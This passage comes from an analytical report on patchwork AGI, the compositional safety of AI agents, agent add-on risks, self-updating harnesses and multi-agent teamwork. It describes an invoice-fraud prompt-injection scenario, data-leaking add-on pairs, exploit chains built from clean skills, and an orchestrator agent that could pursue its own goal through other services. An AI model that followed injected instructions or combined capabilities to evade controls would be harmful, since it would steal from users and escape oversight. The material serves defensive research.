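Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to use many agents because it costs less. They consider frontier models, the most capable available, too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised models might still cost slightly less.

Suppose the office has 1,000 invoices to process. A frontier model costs $1 per invoice, or $1,000 for all of them. A specialised model costs 5 cents per invoice and can handle 900 of them. A router, a program that sends each task to a suitable model, costs 1 cent per invoice. The office would pay $45 for the specialised model, $100 for the frontier model to handle the 100 difficult invoices, and $10 for routing, a total of $155.

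Suppose the frontier model's price falls to 10 cents. Using it for every invoice then costs $100, while the mixed system costs $65. The saving has shrunk from $845 to $35, and the staff time needed to maintain a second model and a router could easily cost more than that. Companies may therefore not use specialised models even when they are slightly cheaper.

Frontier prices also look less prohibitive than the paper suggests. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent costs about $75 a day, which is less than many professionals earn. The cost argument is more convincing for simple tasks that companies repeat in huge numbers than for rare and difficult tasks, such as planning a research programme, where a mistake can cost far more than the model. Many catastrophe scenarios depend on the ability to do these difficult tasks.

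When general capability arrives also depends on the cost of connecting agents. Tomašev and colleagues point to the spread of electricity and information technology, when firms had to reorganise before they benefited and measured productivity fell before it rose. If agents remain expensive to connect, the network will stay sparse and general capability will arrive later. If shared standards cut the cost to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than safeguards such as the monitored agent markets they propose.

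### People as components, and a sudden or gradual shift

Some components of a patchwork may be people. In the original December 2025 version of the paper, Tomašev and colleagues suggested that people doing narrow tasks, perhaps without knowing the wider purpose, could supply legal standing, trusted relationships or a physical body. This makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, and perhaps too easy, because an AI system with enough human help could do almost anything.

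A revised version deals with this problem by counting a network with human members as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, only if the network itself sets the objectives, coordinates the work, and uses people just for specialist or physical tasks. A network that chose its own project and paid a courier to collect the parts could qualify, but a company whose managers decide what its agents work on would not.

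Tomašev and colleagues leave open how quickly a patchwork would form. Skills could accumulate slowly across the network, or a better orchestrator could suddenly use the existing skills much more effectively. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each step succeeds 95% of the time if it goes to the right agent and always fails otherwise. If the orchestrator chooses the right agent 60% of the time, each step has a 57% chance of success, and the whole job has a 0.57¹⁰ chance, or about 0.4%. If a new orchestrator chooses correctly 98% of the time, the chance for the whole job rises to about 49%. The agents have not changed, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

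This calculation overstates the jump if agents can check each other's work and retry, because the old system would then have done better than 0.4%. It still shows that a seemingly small change to one component can greatly increase what a network can do.

People might not recognise a patchwork AGI when it formed. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects. They would also look for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They accept that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives, so observers might have to follow trends instead of waiting for a threshold.

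### Why developers turn tools into agents

Drexler saw little value in building general agents when services could do the same work. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives reasons to expect the opposite. Its "tool AIs" are systems that only give people information, and "want" refers to pressure on users and developers, not to a desire in the software.

Gwern takes the distinction between tools and agents from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Both can calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool then presents its answer to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He thought a very capable AI could work the same way and be far safer than an agent.

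Gwern argues on economic grounds that the person eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose the office assistant takes ten minutes to prepare a payment and a manager takes ten minutes to check it. If the assistant becomes ten times faster, the whole process falls from twenty minutes to eleven, and the manager's check takes about 90% of that time. However fast the assistant becomes, the process cannot run more than twice as fast as it did originally unless the company shortens or removes the check.

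People working with computers may also stop contributing much. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which each player used a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which outside resources to consult. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in records of human Go games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions missing from the records. More generally, Gwern argues that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as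 good as the best tool.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the tool itself is one of the resources available to that person. If the tool is very capable, the best plan may be to use it as an agent.

AI companies have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that they are deliberately making their models more agentic because customers want this. It also argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not developers intend it.

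One reply is that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from a large model trained to predict existing data, and the agent is a thin layer that uses it. This argument was more persuasive when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) played a smaller part. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

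A better reply to Gwern is that Drexler's model already includes agents. Even if every service acts on its own, each may still have a limited task, a limited budget and a fixed stopping point. Gwern explains why companies will let AI systems act, but not why any one system would need broad authority or a goal that outlasts its task. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents. The evidence since then supports Gwern's claim that tools become agents, but it leaves open whether those agents must also be general and long-lived.

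### Whether one trained system beats joined modules

Another objection is that separately designed parts may work together less well than a system trained as a whole. In end-to-end training, developers train the whole system on the final result instead of designing each part and the connections between them. Rohin Shah noted that this approach had overtaken hand-designed structures in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

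In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split that work between an understanding service and a writing service. He also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build them into one system. Ngo did not deny that an advanced AI could have modules, but he doubted that modules whose roles people could specify, or even understand, would be competitive with ones that training had shaped freely.

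He summed up his objection as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Drexler replied that general capability covers many tasks with different end results, so there is no single result to train everything on. He therefore expected developers to build broad capabilities by combining focused ones, each of which they could train end to end. End-to-end training is also easiest within one organisation. The company in the office example cannot train its assistant jointly with its bank's fraud checks or its suppliers' accounts, because it does not control them.

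The large language models of the 2020s partly matched what each side expected. Drexler had envisioned specialised systems providing different services, but developers mostly trained single general models end to end and then adapted them to particular jobs. He later acknowledged that these models made general agents look more accessible than he had thought. Yet companies also commonly build products by connecting such models to tools, databases and other models, much as he had described.

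A network of limited agents could still contain one agent that fits the escape model. Ngo argued that a service able to combine others for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out long-term plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. The orchestrator in a patchwork has a similar job, so it could be such an agent, with the rest of the network as its tools.

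In the discussion of Rohin Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked why people would not build a general agent from services as soon as they could. Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that they would have little reason to, because the services could already do anything the agent could, though he did not fully agree with this himself. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world might be reason enough for some people.

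Dai also doubted that limiting a service makes its output safe. If asked for a way to cure cancer, a planning service could finish its limited task by producing a plan that involves human extinction. Shah conceded that dangerous intermediate goals could appear in the plan even if the service did not pursue them itself. He thought they would be easier to find there, but said he could not really explain why. His intuition is plausible if people read the plan before anyone carries it out, but it offers much less reassurance if the plan goes straight to other agents.

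### The premises that have aged

Tomašev and colleagues cited most models' time horizon on software engineering, which was below three hours, as evidence that agents could not yet complete long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon reflects the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs. The human experts know little about the project beforehand, so a task that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee less time.

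The three-hour figure was already low for the best models when the paper appeared. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model, but even the lower end is well above three hours. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

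METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 has doubled every four to seven months since, the best models would now have horizons of roughly 30 to 70 hours, but this is an extrapolation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the pace of growth is more certain than the level. Different treatments of the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons.

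Longer task horizons weaken the part of the patchwork argument that relies on each agent's lack of skill. An agent that can work through a task of a day or more has less need to hand pieces to specialists. Longer horizons also strengthen the escape threat model, which requires an agent to complete many steps by itself. They don't affect the need for several agents when the barrier is access rather than skill.

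The paper's broader premise, that no single model can do everything people do, has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its capabilities index. METR found a similar gap in judgment in its November tests. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

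These results support the patchwork hypothesis less than they first appear to. Joining agents fills a gap only if at least one of them has the missing ability, or if they can produce it together. If today's models all have weak judgment, a network of them may too, and people will have to supply the judgment. But choosing what to work on requires judgment, and under the revised definition a network that leaves this choice to people is not a patchwork AGI, even in the weaker sense.

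## Why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Agents and tools joined together can have a harmful ability that none of them has alone. In March 2026 Cosimo Spera, of the company Minerva CQ, published a short proof that a system can be unsafe even when every part has been checked and found safe. Other researchers have since looked for the same failure in add-ons for AI agents and in agents whose instructions and tools change over time.

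### Rules that need several capabilities at once

Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes a system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules for combining them. A capability is anything the system can do, whether through a model, a tool or a person's help. Each rule has preconditions, which are the capabilities it needs, and effects, which are the capabilities it adds. A rule fires, adding its effects, only when all its preconditions are present.

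An arrow in an ordinary graph runs from one point to another, so it can show that one capability is enough to obtain a second, but it cannot directly show that a capability requires two others together. In a hypergraph, a single arrow can start from several points. A capability hypergraph is a pair (V, R), where V is the set of capabilities and R is the set of rules. Each rule has the form S → T, where S is its preconditions and T is its effects. In one of Spera's examples, a travel agent can issue an itinerary only if it can book both a flight and a hotel.

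The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying all the rules. It can be computed in three steps:

1. Start with the capabilities in A.
2. Fire every rule whose preconditions are all in the current set, and add its effects.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The procedure always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one capability and V is finite. A faster version keeps a count of each rule's missing preconditions. Whenever the system gains a capability, the program lowers the count of every rule that needs it and fires any rule whose count reaches zero. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to n + mk, so a computer can process a long list of rules quickly once someone has written it.

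Two rules are enough to describe the invoice fraud against the office assistant:

- Read outside email + edit the supplier file → a stranger can change bank details
- A stranger can change bank details + pay bills from the file → money goes to the stranger

In spring, the assistant can read email and edit the file. Its closure includes the stranger's power to change bank details, but no money can leave yet. When the company adds payments in autumn, the remaining rule applies and the closure includes the theft. No two of the three permissions allow the theft, so a company that tested them in pairs would have missed it.

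### A proof with three capabilities

To define safety, we choose a set F of forbidden capabilities. A starting set is safe if its closure contains nothing in F. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can become unsafe when combined, and three capabilities are enough to prove it:

- r: read private files
- s: send data outside the company
- x: private data leaves the company

The only rule is {r, s} → x, and the forbidden set is F = {x}.

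An agent that starts with only r cannot fire the rule, because s is missing. So cl({r}) = {r}, which is safe. Likewise, cl({s}) = {s} is safe. If we combine the two sets, the rule fires and cl({r, s}) = {r, s, x}, which is unsafe because it contains x. So combining safe systems does not always preserve safety.

The proof depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, each capability the combined system reached would follow, through a chain of rules, from a single starting capability. At least one of the two original systems would already have that starting capability, so it could have reached the same result by itself. Two safe systems would then always be safe together.

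A strict enough test of each component can prevent the problem, so Spera goes too far in arguing that better component design cannot fix it. The theorem shows only that it isn't enough to check whether each component can reach anything forbidden by itself. If the company bans every component from sending data, and no rule produces that capability, then no combination of components can leak the files, but the office also loses email. Companies can therefore either limit the parts severely, which makes them less useful, or check what the parts can do together.

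Spera defines a minimal unsafe set as an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. In the office, the permissions to read email, edit the supplier file and pay bills form such a set. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set, so an auditor with a complete list of these sets would know which combinations to look for.

The framework makes some strong assumptions. Pooling treats everything one agent can do as available to all the others, which is a worst case, since a company can isolate its agents. The framework also assumes that capabilities never expire and that adding one can never make an unsafe system safe. Adding a check on changed bank details does make the office safer, but the framework can represent this only through a change to the rules, such as making theft also require a way around the check. And if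 the list of rules leaves out a dangerous combination, the calculation will classify the system as safe.

Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks in which agents use several tools. About 42.6% of the tasks contained at least one joint precondition (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). Most of these dependencies are as harmless as needing both a flight and a hotel, so the figure does not measure danger. It does show that agents often work in ways that a simple graph cannot describe.

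### What was already known

Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. In logic, a rule of the form "if p₁ and p₂, then q" is called a Horn clause, and the closure procedure is a standard way of drawing conclusions from such rules. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski published the relevant theory in 1976. Spera's follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), proves that capability hypergraphs and simple Horn rules are equivalent, so translating one into the other doesn't change what is reachable or safe. Safety researchers can therefore use decades of work on databases. The equivalence also means that the theorem describes a general property of rules with joint preconditions and is not specific to AI.

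Security engineers have long known a practical version of this problem called privilege escalation, in which an attacker combines limited permissions to gain a power that nobody granted.

Computer scientists had also studied what happens when people connect secure systems. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) deals with computers that handle both secret and unclassified information. Roughly, such a computer is secure if users without clearance can learn nothing about its secret inputs from the outputs they see. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force that McCullough co-wrote, gives an example of two secure machines that become insecure once connected.

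Machine A counts the secret messages that enter or leave it. At some point it sends a stop signal and outputs whether its count is odd or even. An unclassified observer who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A also sends its own secret messages at unpredictable times, and any of these could have changed the count. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

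Now suppose an engineer connects the machines so that each sends its secret messages to the other, and A also sends its stop signal to B. Both machines count every message that passes between them. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", at least one secret message must have arrived from outside. Neither machine alone would have revealed this to the observer. Brackin and colleagues add that combining systems with small leaks can produce a large leak.

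McCullough also found a way to avoid the problem. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property called restrictiveness, which a system has if it is built by joining restrictive parts. Roughly, a secret input may not change anything in a machine that affects what unclassified users see later. Machine B fails this test because a secret message just before "stop" changes its announcement. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a weaker property, also survives when parts are joined without feedback. These results suggest that a strict enough test of the parts can guarantee the safety of the whole.

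McCullough's work concerns what an observer can infer, and its two-machine example relies on messages passing in both directions, whereas Spera's theorem concerns what a system can do and needs no feedback. Spera adds a precise version of the problem for AI agents and a way to audit them using closures and minimal unsafe sets. The theorem rules out the argument that a system must be safe because each part passed its own test. How often that argument fails in practice has to be measured.

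### Risky pairs among agent add-ons

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for this failure in agent skills, which are add-ons containing instructions and often scripts. Users download them from public registries such as ClawHub. The study assumes that an agent can use all its installed skills in the same session, without isolation between them.

Researchers had already checked mobile phone apps in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite a study that covered 13 million pairs among 11,996 Android apps. On a phone, the operating system uses fixed rules to control how apps exchange messages. With agent add-ons, the outcome also depends on what the model does.

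The team built a measurement framework called SkillReact and applied it to 1,520 add-ons from ClawHub. Its scanner searches each add-on's code and instructions for signs of eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data over a network, using credentials and starting programs. It then looks for ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. For example, reading files and sending data together count as possible data theft. Network access, writing files and starting programs together count as a possible "dropper", which downloads and runs malware.

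The scanner flagged 869 of the add-ons individually because each contained a forbidden combination. The other 651 passed. Of their 211,575 possible pairs, the scanner flagged 47,075, or 22.25%. In about 72% of the flagged pairs, one add-on could read files and the other could send data, the same combination as in the three-capability proof.

The researchers designed the scanner to miss as little as possible, so it raises many false alarms. For example, it might treat the phrase "no API keys needed" as evidence that an add-on uses credentials. The scanner flagged 47,075 pairs of add-ons, which produced 78,878 hits because one pair can match several forbidden combinations. To estimate how many hits were real, the researchers audited 20 for each forbidden combination, 200 in total. Two language models assessed each sampled hit, and then a person made the final decision. A hit counted as valid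 only if the add-ons actually had the required capabilities and the harm was plausible.

The auditor upheld 39 of the 200 hits. After weighting for how common each combination was, the team estimated that 18.2% of all hits were valid. The study's three main rates differ because they count different things:

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 22.25% | Pairs that the scanner flagged | All 211,575 pairs |
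| 18.2% | Hits that a human audit would uphold (estimated) | All 78,878 hits |
| About 4% | Pairs with a real risk (projected) | All 211,575 pairs |

The projection multiplies the other two rates (22.25% × 18.2% ≈ 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs). This assumes that a flagged pair is as likely to be a real risk as a flagged hit, which may be wrong because one pair can produce several hits. For example, a pair that combines credentials, file reading and network access matches three forbidden combinations, so it counts as three hits. The 18.2% estimate implies about 14,400 valid hits. These would belong to about 4,800 pairs (2.3% of the total) if they all came in groups of three, or about 14,400 pairs (6.8%) if each came from a different pair.

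The 18.2% estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. Hits for possible data theft make up 42.7% of the total, but the auditor examined only 20 of them and upheld two. Upholding one more would have raised the overall estimate by about two percentage points.

There was also only one auditor, who saw the language models' answers before deciding. The two models agreed on 159 hits, and the auditor accepted their verdict every time. Perhaps the models were always right, but the auditor may have deferred to them. A second auditor who could not see the models' answers would help settle this.

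These rates describe possible pairs, and the study did not measure how often people install both add-ons in a pair. Ten add-ons chosen at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs, and on average about 1.8 of those would carry a real risk. Real users choose add-ons that suit their work, so their risk could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues also examined only pairs, so they would have missed a danger that needs three add-ons, just as the invoice fraud needs three permissions.

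### What a system can reach and what a model does

An agent may never use the ingredients for harm that the scanner finds. Wang and colleagues therefore gave models the text of real add-ons and directly asked the models to download a program from an outside address and run it. In nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time, Claude Opus 4.7 issued the download command eight times but never the run command, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The add-ons and the request were the same for all three, so the differences came from the models' propensities.

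A control experiment tested whether the risky pair itself made models more willing. The researchers gave the same request to six models from other developers, changing only the add-ons described in the prompt, and ran three trials per model in each condition.

| Add-ons in the prompt | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Only the add-on that all the risky pairs shared | 12 of 18 (67%) |
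| Only its partner | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 (61%) |

Models complied most often when the prompt contained no add-ons. The sample is too small to conclude that add-ons make models more cautious, but there is no sign in it that the risky pair made models more willing to do harm.

The combination may still be harmful. The models in the control had no working tools, so "complied" meant only that they went along with the request in writing. The Claude models did have tools, but these included a command line, which is enough to download and run a program without any add-ons. Both experiments measured the models' willingness to comply, so neither could show whether a pair of add-ons makes a previously impossible harmful action possible.

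For a system to cause harm, its combined capabilities must make the harm possible, and the model must also have a propensity to use them that way. Suppose the office assistant would hand over a confidential file to anyone who asked. The file stays inside the company as long as the assistant has no way to send data. Once the company connects the assistant to email, the same propensity causes a leak. A different model with the same email access might refuse every such request, so the leak would be possible but would not happen.

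A low propensity to cause harm has to include resistance to being tricked. The assistant in the invoice fraud has no goal of stealing, but it tends to follow instructions it finds in emails. Wang and colleagues ran 27 trials with covert instructions of this kind, and no model attempted the forbidden action. That is mildly reassuring, although a real attacker could try many more wordings.

A larger study, *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026), suggests that attackers can use combinations of add-ons that look clean individually. It compares the problem to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker builds a malicious program out of harmless fragments of code already on a computer. The study analysed 13,598 such add-ons from ClawHub and found 612 chains that broke security rules. About 79% of the chains were exploitable in tests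 covering nine combinations of agent and model. The number of chains is tiny compared with the roughly 92 million possible pairs of add-ons, but the study searched for specific chains that an agent could carry out, whereas SkillReact's 4% is a projection from capabilities that merely occur together.

Closures apply as much to a single agent with several tools as to a group, and can also describe how a patchwork AGI would gain useful abilities. But a closure alone doesn't give the probability of harm.

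### Harnesses that change over time

Two changes that a company tested and approved months apart may be dangerous only in combination. This is more likely if the harness updates itself. Some agents now save lessons from earlier tasks, rewrite their own instructions and create new tools, all without any change to the underlying model.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent has a rule that members of an authorised group may use the bank accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Either update alone is safe, because Bob can use the account only if he is in the group and the account is on the list. With both updates in place, he can use it.

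The team tested whether this happens when agents produce the updates themselves. For each user request and pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. They kept a case only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and could still do its task with each update alone. If the agent then did something unsafe with both updates, they counted it as a compositional failure. Language models behave differently from run to run, so an unsafe action with both updates could be a coincidence. To check for this, they also inspected the agent's actions for evidence that the combination caused the failure.

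There were 43 failures involving two updates. Tests of groups of three updates, in which every single update and every pair was safe, then revealed another 18.

| Benchmark | Failures with two updates | Failures that needed three updates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.01%) | 15 of 138 (10.87%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.18%) | Too few cases to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.53%) | 3 of 578 (0.52%) |

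The researchers did not write harmful updates or hide malicious instructions in the tasks, so ordinary attempts to improve an agent were enough to cause the failures. As with the invoice fraud, testing every pair can miss a dangerous combination, and the three-update cases show that this is more than a theoretical possibility.

The rates are a poor guide to how often deployed agents fail, and Zhang and colleagues did not intend them as one. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B. The AgentDojo cases combined 60 variations of a single banking task with updates from a pool of eleven, so the 22 failures may have only a few distinct causes. Agent-SafetyBench had 11 cases, so its result is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%. Agent Security Bench covered ten kinds of work and had by far the lowest rate.

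The study also shows why an approval can go out of date. When the company approved the assistant's access to the supplier file in spring, the rule for theft was missing only one permission. A reviewer who kept a list of rules with one missing precondition would have known in autumn that the payment permission needed a closer look. Without the list, the reviewer would see only an assistant that could pay bills correctly.

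Zhang and colleagues built a monitor on a similar principle. It uses a hypergraph to record which groups of updates might interact, and checks an action only when every update in one of those groups is active. This avoids much of the work of testing every combination. The monitor reduced the failures involving two updates from 22 to 2 on AgentDojo, from 2 to 0 on Agent-SafetyBench and from 19 to 1 on Agent Security Bench, while checking 20% to 34% of the agent's actions.

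These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice, because it checked actions against the same safety criteria that the benchmarks used to score them. A company would have to write its own criteria, and they might not cover the combination that causes harm. The monitor can also miss a dangerous interaction that its hypergraph does not contain, just as a closure calculation can miss a rule nobody has listed.

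## How much tools, harnesses and teamwork add to a model

A closure calculation shows whether a set of combined components can do a task, but not how well. If tools and teamwork add little skill to a model, assembly matters mostly because it widens access, as in the invoice fraud. If they add a lot, a company could turn a model that passed its safety tests into a much more capable system without retraining it.

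### Tools measured in training compute

In 2023 researchers already had many ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools, prompting it differently, running several copies in a scaffold or choosing the best of many answers. They had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so it was hard to compare a gain in arithmetic with a gain in general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute (the computation spent on training it) to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

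1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Add the technique and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, for example, was a small language model whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain on those questions was therefore more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training.

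Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best had a gain above 26, but each answer took 200 times as much compute.

A gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as useful overall as 20 times more training would, because more training helps with almost everything, while a tool like a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They did not work out how the gains combine, so multiplying them together would be a mistake.

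The estimates also describe old models. Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but developers have since trained models to reason this way without being asked, so the same prompt now adds less. The paper's argument about cost is less dated. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can afford to add tools to one. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by applying safeguards before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

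### Teams that share one agent's budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested what teamwork adds by running nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. Members of a decentralised team debate directly, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with direct exchanges between members. The prompts, tools and total budget stayed the same, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The study used six benchmarks and tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

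| Benchmark | Type of work | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
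| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations. Centralised teams raised success on this task from 34.9% to 63.1%.

Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent check the recipe and another check the inventory, although the crafting agent could have checked both itself. The team used much of its budget on messages.

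Kim and colleagues estimate that teamwork stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the support for it is weaker than that. Their statistical model gives only suggestive evidence that teams help less on easier tasks, once they account for having just six benchmarks. A single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time on PlanCraft, but teams may have failed there because the work is hard to divide rather than because one agent was already good at it.

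The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work. They are not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often.

Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in teams where an orchestrator or other members checked the work, but rose by 4.6% in independent teams. The independent teams had an especially weak design, because the program that joined their answers did not compare them or take a vote.

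Under the patchwork hypothesis, agents with different strengths should do better together. Kim and colleagues found little sign of this in a small test with 13 mixed teams. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher. But all the team members were general-purpose models, so the test does not show what specialists with their own tools or data could add.

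The budget was also very small, averaging about 4,800 tokens per task. In a team of three, that leaves each agent about 1,600 tokens for both its work and its messages.

### Teams in which every agent has a full budget

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested teams of identical agents that had no assigned roles and shared their findings in a common directory. Each team member had the same budget as an agent working alone. The researchers compared each team with the best result from the same number of agents working separately, so a team could not win just by making more attempts.

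The first test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Five separate Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 2.2% of the games, counting a game as solved if any of them finished it. Five communicating agents solved 8.0%. Matching them would have taken 33 separate agents and almost five times as many tokens.

Single agents failed to solve one game, LP85, in all 64 trials, but teams of five solved it in 13 of 20. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. If a single agent had a 4.6% chance of success, 64 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. Even with that chance, at least one of five agents working separately would succeed only about 21% of the time. A single agent given a longer run, with five times the usual budget, still succeeded no more than 10% of the time.

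This is better evidence for the assembly model than the patchwork paper's financial report, in which the agents had different tools. Here every agent had the same model and tools, so the difference came from sharing discoveries. But the gain was concentrated in a few games, as teams of five solved only four of the 25 even once.

Teams also set records on research problems. In one, agents had three hours to write a program that packs irregular shapes into a small rectangle. One agent suggested placing each shape where it would touch as many others as possible, but its version ran too slowly. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's description and made it fast enough to search thoroughly. A third extended it to count contact with the walls. The team scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883 and the previous record was 0.894. In another test, four GPT-5.6 Sol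 agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits, which is about 20% smaller than the best human version.

Communication did not always help. On two of the games, including LP85, five agents sharing one agent's budget did worse than a single agent. This probably explains part of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues, whose teams always had to share a budget. Communicating agents also did no better than agents working separately on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, where agents often could not tell which of two unfinished solutions was better. Park and colleagues conclude that a team needs enough computing power for its members to explore and a reliable way to recognise progress.

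Larger teams can also be wasteful. In tests of web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that as coordination took up more of the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle to coordinate as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. That difficulty is a problem for the version of patchwork AGI in which agents from many companies find and hire each other.

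### Directed teams in two large proofs

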